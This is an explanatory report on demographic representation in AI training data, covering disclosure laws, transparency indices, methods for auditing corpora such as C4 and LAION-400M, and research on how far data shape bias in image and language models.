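California's AB 2013, a law on training data transparency, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers who offer a generative AI system to Californians must post a high-level summary of their training datasets. It covers, among other things, where the data came from, roughly how many items there are and of what types, and whether they include personal information. Developers must also disclose how they cleaned or modified the data and whether they used synthetic data. These last two disclosures could show that developers rebalanced their data, but developers need not say which groups gained or lost representation. The law lets developers decide how much detail "high-level" requires.

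Colorado's 2024 AI law was closer to the EU's approach. It required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and to tell their customers how they had examined the training data for possible bias. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026, and negotiations over a narrower replacement continued, so the 2024 text is a poor guide to what developers in Colorado have to do.

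By contrast, President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order treats the manipulation of racial or sexual representation in a model's outputs as an example of the ideology it opposes. It cites as a warning a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, evidently a reference to Gemini.

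The order governs federal purchases and does not forbid anyone to rebalance a corpus. But a developer that sells one model to everybody has a reason to avoid changes that a federal buyer might call ideological. Targets that match real-world proportions are easier to defend. If women hold 20% of engineering jobs but appear in only 8% of engineer captions, a developer can present raising their share of captions to 20% as a gain in accuracy. Raising it to 50% depends on a view about what a model should show, which is the kind of judgment the order's supporters object to.

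A second executive order, from December 2025, told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It named Colorado's law, on the ground that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results. Critics can reply that a model trained on skewed data may already produce false results. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but the threat of a lawsuit gives states a reason to require less of developers.

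### Voluntary standards

Technical standards could give companies a way to test whether their data is "sufficiently representative". CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting standards on dataset quality and bias to accompany the AI Act. Once the EU formally adopts such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement.

The international standards series ISO/IEC 5259 covers data quality for machine learning, and the technical report ISO/IEC TR 24027 describes ways to measure and treat bias. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance in 2022 that distinguishes statistical bias from bias in institutions and in human judgment. The federal government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its main framework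 for managing AI risks. None of these documents specifies what share of the data any group should have.

### Datasheets and data statements

Researchers had proposed fuller disclosure years before any of these laws. *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated in 2018, lists questions for dataset creators about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, what uses it suits and who will maintain it. Several questions concern representation. If the dataset is a sample, its creators should say whether it represents the larger set and how they checked. If it identifies subpopulations, for example by age or gender, they should explain how and give the distribution of those groups in the dataset.

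Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for text and speech in the same year. A data statement records which variety of a language the data contain, such as the English of a particular region. It also describes the speakers or writers, and separately the annotators who labelled the data, by characteristics such as age, gender, ethnicity and first language. The separation matters because annotators from one group may misjudge another group's speech, for instance by marking a dialect as rude. A data statement would also expose the problem Wang and colleagues found with models trained on what outsiders write about a group, because it records who is speaking as well as who is mentioned.

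Both forms suit deliberately assembled datasets and are much harder to complete for six trillion tokens of web text. A developer can honestly answer that it does not know who wrote the pages. That answer is still useful, because users then know not to treat the corpus as a fair sample of any group. But both forms are voluntary, and neither the EU's public summary nor California's law requires a comparable description of the people in the data.

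### What developers reveal

The broadest survey of disclosure is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of a project that scores large AI developers on how much they make public. It rates 13 companies on 100 indicators, covering matters such as data, risks and effects on society. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports an average score of 40 out of 100, well below the year before, and lists training data among the subjects on which companies are most opaque. The same article reports that xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each and shared no information about the data behind their models. Users of Midjourney's image generator, one of the best known, therefore cannot tell from its disclosures whether a stereotyped picture reflects the training data or something added later.

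The fall in the average may partly reflect changes to the index, so it does not prove that each company became more secretive. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team added indicators, made several others harder to satisfy and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. The low scores still indicate how little outsiders can learn. Because the index measures disclosure rather than representativeness, a company could get a high score by being open about a badly skewed dataset.

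System cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, cover outputs in more detail than training data. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 (August 2025) describes the training data in a few sentences that name broad sources, such as the public internet, partners and users, and then reports the finished model's scores on *BBQ*, the test of stereotyped answers. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) follows much the same pattern. A reader can learn from such a card whether the model assumed that the 72-year-old was the one with poor hearing, but not how often older people appeared in the corpus or whether most of the pages that mentioned them were about illness. Without that information, the reader cannot tell whether better data would help.

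Companies have reasons to say little about their training data. A detailed list of sources helps competitors and gives copyright holders evidence for a lawsuit. Publishing the data itself can also expose personal information. But counts by group would reveal much less than the data does, and companies could release them without naming any websites.

Most of what researchers know about representation in large corpora comes from those that anyone can download. Because the data were open, Díaz and colleagues could find that C4 linked older people with dementia, and Girrbach and colleagues could label the people in LAION-400M, without relying on developers to report this information. Even with open data, someone still has to measure representation. Ettinger and colleagues give the number of web pages left after each stage of filtering for Olmo 3, but anyone who wants to know which people were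 on the discarded pages has to examine those pages.

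## How can a developer audit training data, and what have audits found?

A data audit measures who appears in a corpus, how often, and how they are portrayed. A corpus of six trillion tokens is too large for people to read, so auditors use programs to find signs of a group, such as a pronoun, a dialect or a face, and measure what appears alongside them. These signs identify the people auditors want to count only imperfectly, which causes many of the errors in audits.

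Díaz and colleagues suggest asking first who is in the data, then what the data contain, and then how the people and the content are associated. Checking every group against every topic would produce too many results to use, so they recommend starting with broad questions. They also advise recording whether each figure comes straight from the data or from a classifier, because a classifier can add its own biases.

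### Counting words

The simplest audit of text counts words that name a group. Díaz and colleagues found about 80 million male pronouns in C4 and just under 50 million female ones. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports that mentions of men also outnumber mentions of women in two smaller corpora, one of them a reconstruction of the text behind BERT, an influential language model from 2018.

An auditor needs a list of words for each group, and it is easy to choose bad ones. Some published lists treat "nurse" as a word for women, or include the pair "cow" and "bull". Görge and colleagues require each word to name a group or its members unambiguously, without relying on a stereotype or a personal name. They asked GPT-4.1 for gender words and got more than a thousand for each gender, then checked the most common by hand and kept 142 pairs. For age, they kept 83 words for young people and 81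 for old people but only 19 for the middle-aged, because words such as "parent" cover too many ages.

They then combined the counts into a single score. For M groups,

DR = ½ × sum over k of | cₖ/C − 1/M |

Here cₖ is the number of words that name group k, and C is the total for all the groups. The score is zero when every group has an equal share. Small Heap, a 50-million-token sample of news, Wikipedia and web text, contains 592,243 male words and 235,461 female ones. The female share is 28.4%, so each gender's share is about 0.216 from one half, and DR is 0.216. For five religions the score was 0.409; Christianity accounted for 61% of the words and Buddhism for 1.4%. An auditor who doesn't want equal shares as the target can replace 1/M with another value.

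The gender score hardly changed once the list included the 30 most common words for each gender. But a stable score can still leave out people whom none of the words identify. Díaz and colleagues could not count non-binary people who use "they" because they could not reliably distinguish the singular from the plural. Vocabulary also changes, so a list of disability terms from 30 years ago would miss much of today's writing about disability. And word counts don't measure how many people the data describes, because one long biography can contain as many pronouns as a hundred short posts about different women.

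### Counting what appears nearby

To see how a corpus portrays a group, auditors measure which words or topics occur with it more often than chance would produce. A common measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(g, t) = log [ P(g, t) / (P(g) × P(t)) ]

P(g, t) is the share of items that contain both group g and topic t. If g and t were unrelated, P(g, t) would equal P(g) × P(t) and the PMI would be zero. In the made-up corpus of 1,000 captions, 300 describe women, 76 mention an engineer and six do both. The PMI of women and engineers is the natural logarithm of 0.006 / (0.3 × 0.076), or −1.34, so the pair occurs about a quarter as often as it would by chance. For men and engineers, the PMI is +0.27.

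PMI can pick up rare words because it uses a ratio, whereas association bias uses a difference. "Astronaut", which occurred only in captions of men, has a higher PMI with men (0.36) than "engineer" does. But a word that occurs only once, in a caption about a woman, also gets a high PMI with women (1.20), so auditors usually set a minimum count or consider only common words.

Díaz and colleagues examined which topics co-occurred with terms for sexual and gender identity in LAION-400M. The most common topics for "lesbian" were adult videos and pornography, while those for "transgender" included social issues and discrimination. "Heterosexuality" also appeared mainly with pornography, perhaps because people seldom use the word in other kinds of captions.

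Co-occurrence counts, however, do not distinguish stereotypes from plain facts. In a sample of Common Crawl, the words most strongly associated with "Arab" were mostly names such as "Palestinian", "Israeli" and "Syrian". "Supremacist" often occurs near "white", but the counts alone do not show what the writers thought of the white people they described.

### Scoring the regard shown to a group

Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, tried to fill this gap with a two-stage audit. The first stage searches for 97 keywords covering ten kinds of characteristic, such as religion, nationality and disability. It then discards uses that do not describe a person, since "blind" can refer to a date, "Asian" to a cuisine and "female" to a firefly. To build this filter, the team used the large language model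 Mixtral to label 1,000 sentences per keyword, then trained a much smaller model on those labels. The second stage uses another small model, trained in a similar way, to classify each sentence's regard for the person as positive, neutral or negative.

The team ran both stages on sentences from more than three million English web pages. For a word w and a group a, they calculated two ratios:

Frequency ratio = P(w given a) / average of P(w given a) over all groups of the same kind

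Regard ratio = P(r given w and a) / average of P(r given w and a) over the three kinds of regard r

The three probabilities in the second ratio add up to one, so their average is always a third, and the ratio can never exceed three. The final score is the smaller of the two ratios. A word therefore scores highly for negative regard only if it appears unusually often with the group and tends to appear in sentences that are negative about the group.

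Ranking by this score replaced the names with "terrorist" and "bomb" on the negative list for Arab people, and with "generosity" and "hospitality" on the positive list. The team compared its rankings for 53 nationalities with SeeGULL, an existing collection of stereotypes. The top 500 words contained 47% of SeeGULL's negative stereotypes, up from 25% when the team ranked words by frequency alone.

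Among racial and ethnic groups, white people had the largest share of negative sentences, at over 20%. This doesn't mean the web is most hostile to them, because English-language writers often mention that someone is white only when race is part of the story, as in a report of a racist attack. The keyword search misses white people whose race isn't mentioned. Many of the negative sentences are also accurate news. Any one of them may be harmless, so any problem would come from their number.

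How good are the two classifiers? Auditors often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of one means perfect agreement, and zero means agreement no better than chance. The small model that detects mentions of people agreed with Mixtral with a kappa of about 0.59. On a few keywords, humans agreed with each other and with the models at similar levels (0.56 to 0.70). The regard classifier did well on its test, but the test's answers also came from Mixtral models, so a prejudice shared by those models would not show up as an error. The keyword list also has no terms for age, so this audit could not have found the link between "elderly" and dementia in C4.

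### Stereotype detectors on real text

Görge and colleagues tested how well detectors recognise stereotypes outside the benchmarks researchers normally use. They compared five methods on 237 simple sentences from StereoSet, a benchmark of stereotypes, and 134 human-labelled sentences from Small Heap. Two of the methods were their own: a language model with step-by-step instructions, and the same model followed by a scoring step.

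| Detector | Accuracy on StereoSet | Accuracy on Small Heap |
|---|---|---|
| Görge and colleagues' detector | 93.4% | 68.7% |
| The same with a scoring step | 93.1% | 79.9% |
| ALBERT-v2, a stereotype classifier | 93.4% | 58.2% |
| Perspective API, a comment-moderation tool | 83.7% | 67.2% |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 76.5% | 68.7% |

ALBERT-v2's training data included StereoSet, which helps explain why it did so well on StereoSet and so badly elsewhere. In the scoring step, a larger model labels features of the wording, such as how broadly the sentence generalises and whether the trait is flattering. A formula converts these labels into a strength score between zero and one, and the team ignores cases with low scores.

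The 80% figure probably overstates the detector's accuracy, because the team reports accuracy at the cut-off that worked best on those same 134 sentences. On another 150 sentences about age that the detector had already flagged, the best score on a measure that balances false alarms against missed stereotypes was only about 60%. However, the 134 sentences may have been an unusually hard test. Stereotypes are rare in ordinary text, so instead of sampling at random, the team picked sentences according to how far the detectors agreed about them.

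The rarity of stereotypes also makes such a detector's flags less reliable when a developer runs it on a whole corpus. Suppose one sentence in 100 contains a stereotype, and the detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. In 10,000 sentences it would flag 80 stereotypes and 1,980 harmless sentences, so only about 4% of its flags would be right. A developer who deleted every flagged sentence would remove a fifth of the harmless text about the group.

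### African American Language in 12 corpora

An auditor can use keywords to find text about a group, or a dialect detector to look for text that the group's members may have written. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open, mainly English corpora for African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. For example, "he be driving" in AAL means that he drives habitually.

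The team used an existing classifier, trained on Twitter posts, that estimates how likely a text is to be in AAL. They counted the documents for which AAL was the most likely variety, using a 250-gigabyte sample of each of the four largest corpora. The share was highest, at 0.18%, in RedPajama-v2, which has had relatively little filtering. It was 0.07% in C4 and 0.007% in RedPajama, or about one document in 15,000. It was 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which the team included as a baseline because it keeps only educational pages.

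These figures are far below the Black share of the population. That share is an inexact target, because nobody knows how much American writing is in AAL and many people who speak it write in mainstream English, but the gap is so large that the choice of target hardly matters.

Three native speakers of AAL who had studied linguistics then judged 1,054 of the C4 texts that the classifier had picked out, and found identifiable features of AAL in fewer than half. The classifier did worse when it was more confident. The annotators found these features in 44.7% of the texts that it rated 50–60% likely to be AAL, but in 23.0% of those it rated above 90%. Many of the mistakes were lists of search terms or the names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The real share in C4 could therefore be less than half of 0.07%. It could also be higher, because the annotators did not look for AAL in texts that the classifier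 had passed over.

Much of the text that looked like genuine AAL did not reflect how people speak. In the version of C4 that developers normally use, the annotators thought that 51% of the texts with AAL features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those did not appear to have a human author, and others were companies' social media posts imitating AAL. About 12% of the documents that the classifier flagged in this version shared eight-token sequences with hip-hop lyrics. Lyrics are an authentic use of AAL, but a model that learns AAL largely from them may produce a caricature of ordinary conversation.

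The annotators also judged 28.9% of the texts inappropriate for a model to generate and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes. These two figures are much less certain, because the annotators agreed little on appropriateness (κ = 0.188) and no better than chance on stereotypes (−0.021), but fairly well on whether a native speaker had written a text (0.619). If three native speakers with similar training disagree this much, a developer can't treat one person's or one classifier's judgement as the view of a community.

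Deas and colleagues also caution against simply adding more AAL. Collecting it without involving its speakers can expose private writing, and they cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. A model may need enough AAL in its training data to understand its users, even if it doesn't need to write in AAL.

### Labelling 200 million people in LAION-400M

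Captions often leave out who is in a picture, so auditors usually have to label the images. From 2021 onwards, Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined parts of the LAION datasets and found sexually explicit and hateful material. Girrbach and colleagues labelled every image in LAION-400M that they could still download, about 376 million.

First, a program detected people in the images and drew a box around each one. A person checked 200 images and found that 82.5% were correct, 10% had a box around something that was not a person, and 7.5% lacked a box around someone. The team then dropped any box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels did not reliably match human ones below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

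For gender, three models that can read images labelled three million of the boxes as male, female, mixed or unclear. The team kept 100,000, nearly all with unanimous labels, and used most of these to train a small, fast classifier to label the rest. For race and ethnicity, the team searched the captions for country names and related words, and collected a million boxes for each of seven categories. They kept a box only if all three models agreed with the caption. In the Black category, 33.5% of the boxes passed, compared with only 2.7% in the Latino category. The team then trained a second classifier on the boxes that passed.

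The gender classifier was right on 97.2% of held-out test images and the race classifier on 87.3%. But the test images had passed the same agreement checks, so the scores mostly measure accuracy on clear cases.

About 42% of the boxes showed men, 35% showed women, and the rest were mixed or unclear. About 28% showed White people, around four times the share that showed Black people, the next largest group. More than half had no clear race label.

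The team then retrieved the images whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime and compared each group's share of these images with its share of the whole collection. The change is

Δ = (share among crime captions − usual share) / usual share

A group that makes up 4% of the labelled images in general and 6% of those with crime captions has a Δ of +50%. Among images with crime captions, the share was 57% higher than in labelled images generally for men, 51% higher for Black people and 206% higher (slightly more than triple) for Middle Eastern people. It was 22% lower for both White and East Asian people. The tone of captions showed a similar pattern. Among non-neutral captions, 33% were negative when the image showed men and 21% when it showed women. The share was 40% for Middle Eastern people, the highest of any racial or ethnic group.

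The captions counted here may not describe the people pictured as criminals. The list of crime words includes "prosecution" and "arrest", so an image may show a lawyer, a police officer or a victim. It also includes "battery", which usually means a power source. An image generator still learns from the pairing of image and caption, whatever the reason for it.

To find subtler associations, the team had a model describe individual people, then calculated the PMI between 14 gender-race combinations and more than 2,000 topics. Firearms and the military ranked high for Middle Eastern men, and pregnancy and flowers ranked high for White women. Some results look like errors of the method, such as the high rank of volcanic eruptions for Black women. The programming language Java also ranked high for Southeast Asian people, evidently because it shares its name with an Indonesian island.

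### How reliable are the race labels?

Two people labelled the race or ethnicity of figures in 648 images, and the classifier agreed with them almost as much as they agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.638 between the classifier and each person, and was 0.654 between the two people. The gap is small partly because people often disagree, which a better classifier would not change. They were especially likely to differ over who looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and over who looked East Asian or Southeast Asian.

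Labelling errors probably affect the totals less than the fine distinctions. In tests, the classifier marked White people as "unclear" more often than others, so their true lead may be larger than the audit suggests. The 206% figure for Middle Eastern people is less reliable, since it depends on a small category that people often confuse with others. The classifier could also have learned to rely on clothing or surroundings, as the gender classifier sometimes did. If a war-damaged street made it more likely to choose "Middle Eastern", part of the link with violence would come from the labelling. An auditor could test this by blurring the backgrounds and labelling the same people again.

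Even a perfect audit of a corpus does not describe the model trained on it. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) examined a model trained on hospital notes and found 32 significant associations, 21 of which contradicted the counts in those notes.

### Objections to inferring identity

Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge that labelling people by appearance can misgender them, and that later users may treat the labels as facts. Racial labels have a more basic problem, because the categories themselves mix skin colour, ancestry and geography.

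The defence of using perceived labels is that stereotypes are based on appearance. An image model that learns to associate Middle Eastern-looking men with guns does so from how the men look in pictures, regardless of how they identify. Perceived labels may therefore measure the right thing in an audit of portrayal, but they are much weaker evidence about inclusion. The gender labels have no non-binary category, partly because human labellers in another dataset used it for less than 1% of people. An audit with these labels cannot show that non-binary people are missing, and a developer who relies on it to balance a corpus between men and women may leave them out altogether.

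Labelling people by race also raises a privacy objection. Nobody asked the people in LAION-400M for permission, and a list of images sorted by apparent ethnicity could help someone build a surveillance system. Girrbach and colleagues release the gender and race labels and the classifiers only on request, to people who accept their terms. This restriction protects less than it seems to, because they openly publish the written descriptions of individuals, which can mention a person's apparent gender or traditional dress.

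Girrbach and colleagues recommend that future image collections let people identify themselves where possible. The collector would have to contact them, explain the purpose and get their consent. People would need to be able to choose several answers, answer in their own words or decline to answer, and later change or withdraw what they had said. In the EU, the conditions of Article 4a would apply to some of this information if a developer relied on that exception to use it.

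None of this is feasible for 100 million scraped images, but it is easier when a developer knows where the data came from. The developers of the Dutch model GPT-NL, for instance, chose mostly curated and moderated sources over Common Crawl, hoping to reduce bias (*GPT-NL Public Corpus*, 2026). A publisher can often contact its contributors, but a developer who uses a web crawl usually cannot.

A small self-reported sample could also be used to correct a large automatic audit, by measuring the classifier's error rates. Suppose the classifier recognises 90% of a group's members and wrongly assigns 2% of everyone else to the group. If it puts 5% of a corpus in the group, the true share is (0.05 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 3.4%. The correction works only if the error rates are the same in the sample and the corpus, but volunteers who sit for a clear photograph may be easier to classify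 than strangers in the background of a web image.

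## How much of a model's bias comes from its training data?

Researchers can trace a model's bias to its data only if they have a public corpus, a model trained on it, and a way to measure the same association in both. They can't do this for the leading commercial models, whose developers keep their corpora private. The best evidence concerns gender in image models, where simple counts from the data predict about two-thirds of the variation in bias across concepts. The evidence for race is much weaker.

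### Gender in LAION-400M and in image models

Girrbach and colleagues used their gender labels for LAION-400M to make this comparison. They took 3,710 words, mostly for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", from two published lists. They kept the words that appeared at least 100 times in the captions, 2,261 from one list and 356 from the other. For each word, they found the images that had it in their captions and showed only men or only women. They measured dataset bias as the share of those images that showed women.

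They then measured bias in two kinds of model. CLIP scores how similar a text is to an image. For each word c, the team calculated

d(c) = (average similarity to images of women − average similarity to images of men) / standard deviation of the similarities

A positive value means that CLIP matches the word more closely with women. Stable Diffusion generates images, so the team gave it prompts such as "A picture of a sailor" and recorded the share of women in the results. Two versions of the model each generated 100 images for each of the 3,710 words, or 742,000 in total. The team counted only pictures of one person whom a classifier could label as male or female.

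Finally, they fitted a straight line that predicts model bias from dataset bias, and measured the fit with R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

An R² of one means the line predicts the bias of every word exactly, and zero means it does no better than using the average for every word. With the longer list, R² for CLIP ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, depending on which images of men and women the team used. It was highest with images from LAION-400M itself. For the two versions of Stable Diffusion, R² was 0.64 and 0.63. The shorter list gave a weaker fit, probably because it has more general words, such as adjectives, that often describe things other than people.

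The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not perceived as White. This method therefore could not show how far models inherit the association that the audit found in the data, where Middle Eastern people appear disproportionately with crime captions.

### What the straight line leaves out

R² measures only how well the line predicts differences between words, so these results don't show that data cause 60–70% of gender bias. Suppose that, for every word, a model drew women exactly half as often as they appeared in the data. R² would be one, even though the model would be far more skewed towards men than its data. A high R² therefore doesn't mean that balancing the data would remove two-thirds of the bias.

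The correlation also doesn't prove that the data caused the bias, since nobody changed the data and retrained the models. Sailors are probably mostly men in other web collections too, so a model trained on a different crawl might match LAION-400M almost as well. Stable Diffusion itself was trained on parts of a larger collection, LAION-5B, which the team assumed to be similar. A causal link is still likely, because training pushes a model to reproduce such patterns, but experiments that change the data test it more directly.

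Some of the other 30–40% must be measurement error, from wrong gender labels and from judging each word on only 100 pictures. Girrbach and colleagues also suggest that bias can spread indirectly between words. If "welder" often appears near "helmet", and "helmet" mostly appears with men, a model may draw more male welders than the captions about welders would predict. The relationship between bias in the data and bias in the model is also slightly curved, but fitting a curve raised R² by only one to three percentage points. Finally, they suggest that models may amplify the bias in their data.

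### Do models amplify bias?

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 62 occupations. They measured amplification as

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. In their example, women make up 25% of the engineers in the training images but 10% of those that the model generates. Amplification is then 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points.

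Average amplification was 12.57 points, using four short prompts per occupation and 500 images per prompt. But the prompts never mentioned gender, whereas 59.5% of the training captions did. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. For example, 68% of captions for female mechanics mentioned gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. When captions for engineers left gender out, only 10% of the images showed women, the same share as in the model's output.

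The team therefore repeated the comparison with captions that were more like the prompts.

| Training captions compared | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Those without gender words | 8.66 |
| Those worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Those worded most like the prompts, without gender words | 4.35 |
| Any, with the captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 |

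The last figure understates the amplification, because many of those captions specified a gender and the model nearly always followed them. For captions that didn't specify a gender, amplification was 2.05 points, more than chance would explain. Seshadri and colleagues also could not examine the component that processes the prompts, which comes from a version of CLIP whose training data are private. Some amplification remains, but most of the original 12.57 points came from comparing dissimilar texts.

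This matters to a developer who wants to correct the data, even though a user who types "a photo of an engineer" still sees a woman only one time in ten. Adding pictures with the caption "female engineer" could bring the overall share of women to 50% but leave the word "engineer" on its own almost as strongly associated with men as before. Seshadri and colleagues recommend that curators consider how people write prompts, and suggest rewriting captions to match.

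How much a model amplifies bias also depends on how people run it. Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and removes it in steps. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) gave version 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and changed only the number of steps. The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and tended to rise with more steps, so the share of women could fall from about one in 20 to about one in 77.

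They also trained small models on pictures of digits whose background colours usually matched the digit, which let them set the bias in the data exactly. The colours matched less often than in the data when they made the model follow its instructions loosely, and more often when they made it follow them strictly, so a single trained model could reduce or amplify the same bias. Roos and colleagues add that some studies of "amplification" compare a model's output with real-world statistics, which cannot show whether the skew came from the data or the model.

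The dispute extends to language models. *How far can bias go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) reports that imbalances in pretraining data strongly influence a language model and that the model amplifies them. The objection about comparing unlike texts could apply here too, since a corpus mentions jobs in long passages and researchers usually test models with short prompts.

### Diseases and race in The Pile

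How often a disease and a racial group appear together in training text can be a poor predictor of how strongly a language model associates them. In *Cross-Care* (2024), Chen, Gallifant and colleagues counted how often 89 diseases appeared near words for six racial or ethnic groups in The Pile, a public text corpus. They then tested models trained only on The Pile with sentences stating, for example, that patients with a disease are usually Black, and ranked the groups by the probability the models gave each sentence. For 15 of the diseases, they could also rank the groups by actual prevalence in the United States.

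They compared rankings with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of groups in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Five groups make ten pairs. If two rankings agree on seven pairs and disagree on three, τ is (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4. Between the models' rankings and real prevalence, τ was close to zero, so the models' rankings gave almost no information about which groups get these diseases more often.

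The models' output usually matched The Pile more closely than it matched reality, especially for gender, but for race the match was still poor. In The Pile, White people were the group mentioned most often with 87 of the 89 diseases, whereas the models often ranked Black people first. Indigenous people were second from last in The Pile for 86 diseases, but the models nearly always ranked Hispanic people second from last.

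Some of the mismatch may come from how the team counted. They lacked the resources to separate "white" as a race from "white" in "white blood cells", which is a serious problem in medical text. They also counted any mention of a race within 250 tokens of a disease, even if it did not describe who had the disease. The study therefore shows that crude counts are a poor guide to a model's racial associations, but more careful counts might do better.

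### When language models learn stereotypes

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, compared pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy/diligent people". For each pair, they measured the matching association in a sample of the model's training data, such as whether "Italy" was more closely associated with "lazy" or "diligent". When the stereotype was stronger in the data, the model tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence more strongly, even after they controlled for how common the words were.

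The timing supports a causal explanation. The team tested more than 780 model versions saved at different points in training. The correlation was absent at the start, became significant by step 2,000 and then persisted. In one model with a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), bias rose most sharply within the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was also learning to predict ordinary language.

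A model's bias also depends on chance during training. Yahia and colleagues compared ten models that differed only in the random seed, which sets, for example, a model's starting values. Overall bias scores on one benchmark differed by up to 3.94 percentage points, and scores for stereotypes about physical appearance by up to 19.44. A gap of that size between a model trained on cleaned data and one trained on uncleaned data could therefore be due to chance.

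A small corpus also makes it possible to look inside the model. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a model on 37 novels by women from the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The most prominent themes they found in its internal signals were gender and kinship, which are also central to the novels. They didn't compare it with a model trained on other books, so the result doesn't show how much the choice of novels mattered.

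Other methods estimate which training examples most influenced a particular output. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that using only one type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

### Does later training remove the bias?

Fine-tuning, and the training on people's preferences between answers that usually follows it, could in principle undo biases a model learned in pretraining. Yahia and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion parameters and found that this later training left overall bias scores nearly unchanged.

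They also looked for the cause inside smaller models from three families. First they added noise to the model's internal representation of the group word, such as "Italy", to disrupt the stereotype. Then they restored the original signals one place at a time to see which brought it back. Signals copied from the pretrained version into the later version, or the other way round, restored the stereotype about as well as the model's own. Later training had apparently preserved the mechanism behind the stereotypes. It changed their strength, but not consistently. Stereotypes about professions became 14.1% stronger in OLMo 2 and 8.9% weaker in Llama 3.2.

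These tests score ready-made sentences rather than a model's own writing. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had OLMo 3 write stories about people in 15 occupations without stating their gender. After fine-tuning, the odds that the person was a woman were 2.31 times as high as in the pretrained model. They were 2.77 times as high after preference training and 3.14 times as high after the final stage. An odds ratio of 3.14 would raise a 50% share of women to 76%, and a 10% share to 26%.

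The stereotypes remained after this shift, with carpenters and mechanics still the least likely to be women and secretaries and nurses the most likely. For most of the jobs, the model now wrote about women more often than their share of the US workforce. Some of the first increase may come from a change in the prompt, because the pretrained model continued an opening line while the later versions followed an instruction.

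Gadhia and colleagues could not explain the increase by counting words in the fine-tuning data. Words for women were only 7.7% more common there than words for men, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. A developer who looked only at those mentions would have expected more men in the stories.

Other research is more favourable to later training. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) swapped names in sentences where the name should not affect the answer. They found that instruction tuning (fine-tuning a model to follow requests) reduced bias, but that larger models were more biased. They tested politicians, countries and companies, so their result may not hold for protected groups. For diseases, Chen and colleagues found that later training made Llama 2 70B favour women over men more often and Black people less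 often, but did not bring its rankings closer to real prevalence.

### Prejudice against a dialect

Later training can also teach a model to describe a group favourably while it still judges the group's speech harshly. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showed this in 2024 with a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners rate the same message in two accents. Models described African Americans fairly positively when a prompt named the group, but made negative judgements when only the dialect suggested the writer's race (*Dialect vs Demographics*, 2026). The gap was especially wide in newer models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4.

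The test gives a model a tweet in African American Language (AAL), then the same message in Standard American English, and asks it to complete a sentence about the writer. For a trait t, such as "lazy", the score is

q(t) = average of log [ P(t given the AAL tweet) / P(t given the standard tweet) ]

A positive score means the model associates the trait more with AAL. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.02 after an AAL tweet and 0.01 after its standard version, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69.

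Hofmann and colleagues tested finished models, which differ in many ways besides their later training. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) instead trained Llama 3 8B with three methods of learning from preferences and measured its associations with each dialect before and after. At first, the model associated both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with AAL, and neutral ones with Standard English. None of the methods changed this pattern much. A second model, Mistral, began with a different pattern and also kept it. Associations changed more easily when the prompt named a race.

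Barnhart and colleagues also tried preference data in AAL, using GPT-3.5 Turbo to translate existing examples. This moved some associations towards AAL but didn't change the overall pattern. Authentic AAL might work better, because machine translations may not resemble how people speak. The researchers also used far less training than a commercial developer would, though they did examine Meta's extensively trained version of Llama 3. They concluded that current methods can substantially change a model's biases only by introducing new ones.

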